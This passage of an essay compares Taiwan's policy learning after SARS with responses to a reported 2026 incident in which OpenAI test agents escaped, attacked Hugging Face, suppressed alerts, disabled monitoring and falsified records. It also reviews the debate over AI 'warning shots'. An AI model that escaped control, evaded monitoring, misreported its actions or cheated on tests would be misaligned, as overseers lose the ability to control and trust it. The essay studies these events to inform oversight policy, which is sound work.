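By this count, early December 2026 corresponds to late November 2003, when Taiwan had neither the new Act nor the center but already had the provisional SARS statute. Legislators had passed that statute ten weeks after the first patient arrived. Ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, the companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House. The difference is understandable, since people were dying in Taipei's hospitals in May 2003, and an attack that exposed five test datasets creates less pressure.

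The comparison also assumes that the AI episode ended in July, which is doubtful. Taiwan's legislators could study SARS after the epidemic had ended, but OpenAI's agents escaped again in September. Bonta alleges in his complaint that in early October the company reported that agents operating inside it had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Repeated incidents could keep legislators' attention on the subject, as bird flu scares may have done in Taiwan. They could also come to seem normal if none does serious harm.

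### What it is too early to judge

It is not yet clear whether Congress will act. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. The Hugging Face incident cannot fully explain that result, because data centers are a political issue for reasons unrelated to escaped agents. The incoming leaders have not agreed on whether to create a special committee on AI.

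It is also too early to know whether OpenAI's new controls work. A long period without reported escapes would be encouraging only if outsiders could check that the company was still looking for them and publishing what it found. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot, and OpenAI has also used the term "warning shot", so at least some of the people closest to the attack recognised the danger. It is unclear whether they can turn that recognition into rules that bind every developer.

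Even a law passed in early 2027 would be only a first sign, since Canada also made reforms soon after SARS and then let many of its preparations decay.

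## The argument over whether AI can have its own SARS

Years before the incidents of 2026, people who worried about AI were arguing over whether a survivable failure would make governments and companies act. Several used COVID-19 as a test case. They looked mostly at the United States and western Europe, where SARS had done little harm, so Taiwan's record is a useful check on their conclusions.

### Who expects a warning

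The hopeful view requires AI to do visible but limited harm before it does irreversible harm. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that early writers on AI safety often doubted this would happen, because they expected a dangerous system to seem fine until it was too late to stop. The essay argues that such a scenario is less likely now, partly because AI has turned out to be very good at some tasks and poor at others, so a system could attempt something harmful and fail in public. It also says that almost nobody is planning for such an event, especially an ambiguous one.

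*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* sets a high standard for an adequate warning. People would have to catch a model subverting security measures in a way that makes sense only if it is misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and trying to escape. The Hugging Face attack meets part of this standard. The agents were skilled, and they acknowledged in writing that the attack was unethical. But if METR is right about their motive, they wanted to pass a test, and people could cite the same transcripts as evidence of either cheating or misalignment.

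### What Krakovna took from the pandemic

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2020) asked what would happen if advanced AI arrived gradually, in a "slow takeoff" where the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A slow takeoff should give people time to learn from weaker systems, heed warnings and agree there is a problem. Krakovna observed that the pandemic had offered the same advantages and most institutions had wasted them. Western governments had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing, but people were still comparing the virus to flu in March. She concluded that without better institutions, a slow takeoff might be little safer than a fast one.

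She wrote that the lessons of SARS "were not successfully generalized to covid-19" because the new virus had different properties. She noted that governments varied a lot in how well they acted on warnings, but she did not separate places that had been through SARS from the rest. Her claim fits Canada's care homes and Singapore's dormitories, but not Taiwan in 2020, where much of what officials had built after SARS worked. One difference she named, COVID-19's "higher virulence", is wrong if she meant deadliness, since SARS killed a far larger share of the people it infected.

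Other writers have made the opposite claim too loosely. MIT Technology Review's *How to manage a pandemic* (2020) credited experience of SARS outbreaks for better responses in Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan, although Japan had no confirmed SARS cases and South Korea had three. The security scholar Wesley Wark told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that early success in Australia, New Zealand, Taiwan and South Korea was rooted in SARS, "a memory that stuck". Australia had six SARS cases and New Zealand had one. Only places that had a close call with SARS can serve as evidence that governments learn from close calls.

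Krakovna became slightly more hopeful in a later note on her post. She thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, although Britain had delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas, and some countries had banned travel over Omicron when it was already spreading inside them. The faster reaction suggested to her that institutions improve with practice, at least against warnings like those they have met before, and that limited AI disasters might have the same effect.

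### Soares and the ban that did not come

Nate Soares (2022) drew a more pessimistic lesson in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. In early 2021 he had urged others in the effective altruism movement to push for better policy on biological risks, as practice for AI policy. His test was whether governments would agree to ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. He thought this should be far easier than restraining AI, because only a few researchers want to do such work and governments often fund it, whereas companies stand to make fortunes from AI. By 2022, he wrote, the campaign had achieved "approximately nothing".

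He considered two replies. The first was that AI might go well with only small interventions from governments, a view he admitted he did not really understand. The second was that the people giving sensible advice in 2021 were perhaps too junior and would have more influence by 2041. He had some sympathy for this, but asked why their influence should grow so much in that time.

The test has two weaknesses. COVID-19 is a warning about gain-of-function research only if the virus came from a laboratory, which remains disputed, so a government could take the pandemic very seriously and still see no reason for a ban. Soares also judged the response after only about two years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal funding for the most dangerous research of this kind suspended until officials had written a new policy, though a funding pause in one country is much less than a global ban.

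Readers replied to the essay with cases where governments had acted strongly, including the response to the September 11 attacks, the programme that secured Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and the repair of computer systems before the year 2000. One argued that action depends on factors such as whether the danger threatens decision-makers personally and whether they have options ready. A defender of Soares answered that controlling advanced AI is harder than any of these cases, so a plan that relies on governments needs at least one government to perform better than any ever has.

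That exchange gets closest to the real disagreement. Taiwan's experience supports the optimists' claim that a government can turn a disaster into lasting law, since Taiwan did so within a year. But it doesn't show that the result would be good enough, because Taiwan's new system held COVID-19 back for two years and then struggled against Omicron.

### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, based his argument in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) on a 1968 experiment. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students answer questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did not report it, even when they were coughing. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that people in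 groups fear looking foolish more than they fear the fire. An alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would have no such alarm. There would be signs that AGI was near, but people would always be able to dispute them. These signs were his main subject, rather than accidents that hurt someone, which come under what he calls the law of continued failure. He wrote that a country careless enough to protect everyone's bank accounts with a nine-digit number will not suddenly become competent after a hundred million of those numbers leak. He made an exception for systems that already do most things right and fail in only one or two steps.

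Taiwan in 2003 is a good test of this law, because many of its hospitals had neglected the WHO's recommendations and the government still corrected a great deal within two years. Yudkowsky could reply that Taiwan already had a capable health agency and national insurance records, so it fell under his exception. But the law predicts very little if anyone can move a country into the exception after it succeeds. The law would have predicted another failure if applied in advance to OpenAI, whose staff had noticed the agents' message board weeks before the attack, and an agent did escape again in September.

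Katja Grace (2021), who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubted that even real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people stayed in their seats while an alarm rang. She thinks concern usually grows through conversation. One person mentions a smell, another goes to look, and each worried person makes it less embarrassing for the next to speak. Biologists' unease about combining DNA from different organisms grew this way in the 1970s, until they held a conference on the risks. Concern about the ozone layer also began with small groups of researchers, and bans on ozone-depleting chemicals followed a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences.

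These cases show that people can act without one undeniable event, but the process took years, and Grace conceded that it does not look "obviously up to the challenge" of AI.

### One attack, several conclusions

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern raised another difficulty after Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved in 2023. In a comment quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Gwern wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing very bad has happened at that point, so another observer can call the same event a minor bug that a patch will fix.

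Reactions to the Hugging Face attack partly bear this out. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the attack was a warning shot and showed that capable agents could bypass safeguards by themselves, but also stressed that the test conditions did not reflect its normal products. Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control* reports an interview in which Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also called the attack an alarm signal. He advised other companies to strengthen their defences because attacks like this would become common.

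Patria.cz's *Autonomní agent AI se při bezpečnostním testu vymkl kontrole, uvedla OpenAI* reports other responses. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for mandatory independent testing, mandatory disclosure of incidents and international cooperation. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, said his firm had seen similar results from its own agents without using the newest models. If he is right, rules that cover only the leading developers would miss much of the problem.

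None of these people dismissed the attack, which is better than one would expect from Gwern's argument. One reader of Soares's essay mentioned a prediction market that gave only a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That figure looks low given OpenAI's statement, though a company's wording is weak evidence of what a whole field believes. Those who agreed that the attack was a warning still disagreed about what to do about it.

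### How far the comparison with SARS holds

SARS and COVID-19 came from related viruses that spread in similar ways, so Taiwan could reuse most of what it had built after SARS. Nobody knows what the AI equivalent of COVID-19 would be. Stronger sandboxes would help against another agent that breaks out through a software flaw, but they would do little against a system that behaves well in every test or one that persuades its operators to give it access. The comparison works best if the cause stays the same while the effects grow. For example, training that rewards agents for passing tests by any means could lead to cheating now and to something worse in more capable systems. A developer who fixed that training would be safer against both.

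Taiwan also knew what to do, because doctors had used isolation and quarantine for centuries. Legislators mainly had to settle who could order them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told reporters in July that AI laboratories and government evaluators needed to be able to contain such incidents, monitor them and notify the victims, and that none of these capabilities existed yet. She overstated the point, since Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the attack. But nobody has a proven way to train a highly capable agent to stay reliably within its limits, which would be a more fundamental remedy.

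The harm from SARS was visible to anyone who saw the banners in the windows of Hoping Hospital, and a laboratory test could show who had the disease. The damage at Hugging Face was visible mainly to specialists. Investigators could identify the source because the agents left traces and OpenAI disclosed what it found in its records. A more careful system might leave fewer traces, and a less open developer might not disclose what it found. People could then learn little even from severe harm, because they would still be arguing about its cause, as they are about the origin of COVID-19.

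Taiwan had more than sixteen years between the two epidemics and set up its new law and command center within the first two years. OpenAI's next reported escape came ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Legislatures can rarely act that quickly, though companies can change their own rules in that time. However, preparations can decay over a long gap, as Canada's did.

The comparison is weakest on who bears the harm of acting late. SARS was killing people Taiwan's leaders governed, and quarantine protected Taiwan whatever other governments did. An AI company that holds back a model loses revenue and perhaps its lead, while much of the damage from an escaped model would fall on outsiders. A country that restrains its own developers is still exposed to systems built elsewhere. Soares's point about economic pressure therefore holds even though his test is weak. Courts could make developers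 pay for some of the damage, and fear of a backlash against the whole industry may prompt AI companies to act, as it prompted nuclear operators after Three Mile Island.

### An illustration: how many warnings come first

Even if every warning taught something, there might be few of them. The calculation below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Let *L* be the lowest severity at which an event teaches people, and *U* the severity beyond which nobody can recover. Suppose that event severities are independent and follow a power law with exponent *a*, so that an event that reaches *L* has a probability of *x*^(−*a*) of being at least *x* times as severe as *L*. A smaller *a* makes extreme events more common.

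An event that reaches *L* therefore also exceeds *U* with probability *p* = (*L*/*U*)^*a*. The expected number of teaching events before the first unrecoverable one is:

(1 − *p*)/*p* = (*U*/*L*)^*a* − 1

If *U* is 100 times *L*, the average number of warnings is 99 when *a* is 1, but only 9 when *a* is 0.5. In the second case the number varies widely, with a 10% chance that the first event to reach *L* is already unrecoverable and a slightly more than 50% chance of six warnings or fewer.

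AI could easily break these assumptions. As systems become more capable, each failure can do more damage, so the chance of exceeding *U* would rise over time. Systems may also conceal failures, and OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records. The last two rows of the table show how much such changes matter.

| Assumptions, with *U* 100 times *L* | Average number of warnings |
|---|---|
| *a* = 1 | 99 |
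| *a* = 0.5 | 9 |
| *a* = 1 at first, but the chance of exceeding *U* doubles with each event | About 5 |
| *a* = 0.5, and people notice only one warning in ten | 0.9 |

In the last case, there is a 53% chance that people notice no warning before the unrecoverable event. A system that deliberately waited until it could succeed would produce no small failures, so the formula would not apply to it. But if developers learn from early failures, later ones should become rarer or milder, which would allow more warnings before a disaster than the formula predicts.

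The ratio of *U* to *L* matters too. If people can learn from an event as deadly as SARS, and only the death of everyone on Earth is unrecoverable, the ratio is about ten million, and even *a* = 0.5 gives more than 3,000 warnings. But people could permanently lose control of an AI system long before it killed anyone, so deaths may be the wrong measure. Nobody has the data to estimate *a* for AI. The formula also counts only opportunities to learn, which people can waste.

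### Drills, reports and laws written in advance

Since a formative disaster might come too late or kill too many people, the alternative is to prepare without one. Grace points out that people build fire alarms, which is a reason to think this is possible. Someone decides in advance how much smoke should set off an alarm, and an authority tells everyone to leave. The person who writes such a rule when there is no fire can be cautious without looking frightened. An equivalent rule for AI might halt a training run after a specified kind of event until outsiders had examined it.

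OpenAI has a similar rule requiring staff to respond to alerts within 30 minutes, but according to California, they took far longer in September. A company can ignore a rule it wrote for itself, so an outside authority needs to enforce it, as one did with Taiwan's hospital rules after 2004.

New Zealand and Australia are the best evidence that governments can act without a disaster of their own, though they could learn from countries already fighting the same virus. The Y2K repairs also came without an earlier disaster, but everyone knew the deadline and programmers knew how to fix the problem. The ozone case is closer to AI because governments acted on a scientific argument that some people still disputed.

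There is good evidence that drafting laws in advance helps make better use of a shock, as Taiwan's provisional SARS statute and the US oil spill law showed. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes a similar case about individuals. Its author saw the arrival of ChatGPT as a warning only after years of thinking about what such a system would imply, and because of that thinking. The essay argues that several earlier warnings failed because even experts could not agree on what was happening.

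COVID-19 is the best evidence against relying on substitutes. A commentary in the South China Morning Post points out that SARS, MERS, the 2009 influenza and Ebola had given "ample warning". The WHO had revised its rules for outbreaks after SARS, and in 2016 the World Bank set up a fund to help poor countries in a pandemic. The US government's rehearsal in 2019 did not prevent a poor response the next year. Similarly, Taiwan's isolation wards were not ready in 2003, even though the law already required them.

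These failures suggest that preparation does not work when nobody has to act on what a drill or a report reveals. They do not prove that people learn only from disasters, and Canada's experience shows that people may not learn even from those. Incident reporting may be the easiest alternative to try with AI, because incidents are already happening. Airlines learned from near-misses only when they recognised the danger, so AI incident reports would need to describe what an agent did and what it could have reached, as well as the damage. If Anthropic had noticed its own models' earlier break-ins and been required to report them promptly, OpenAI might have checked its sandboxes before July.
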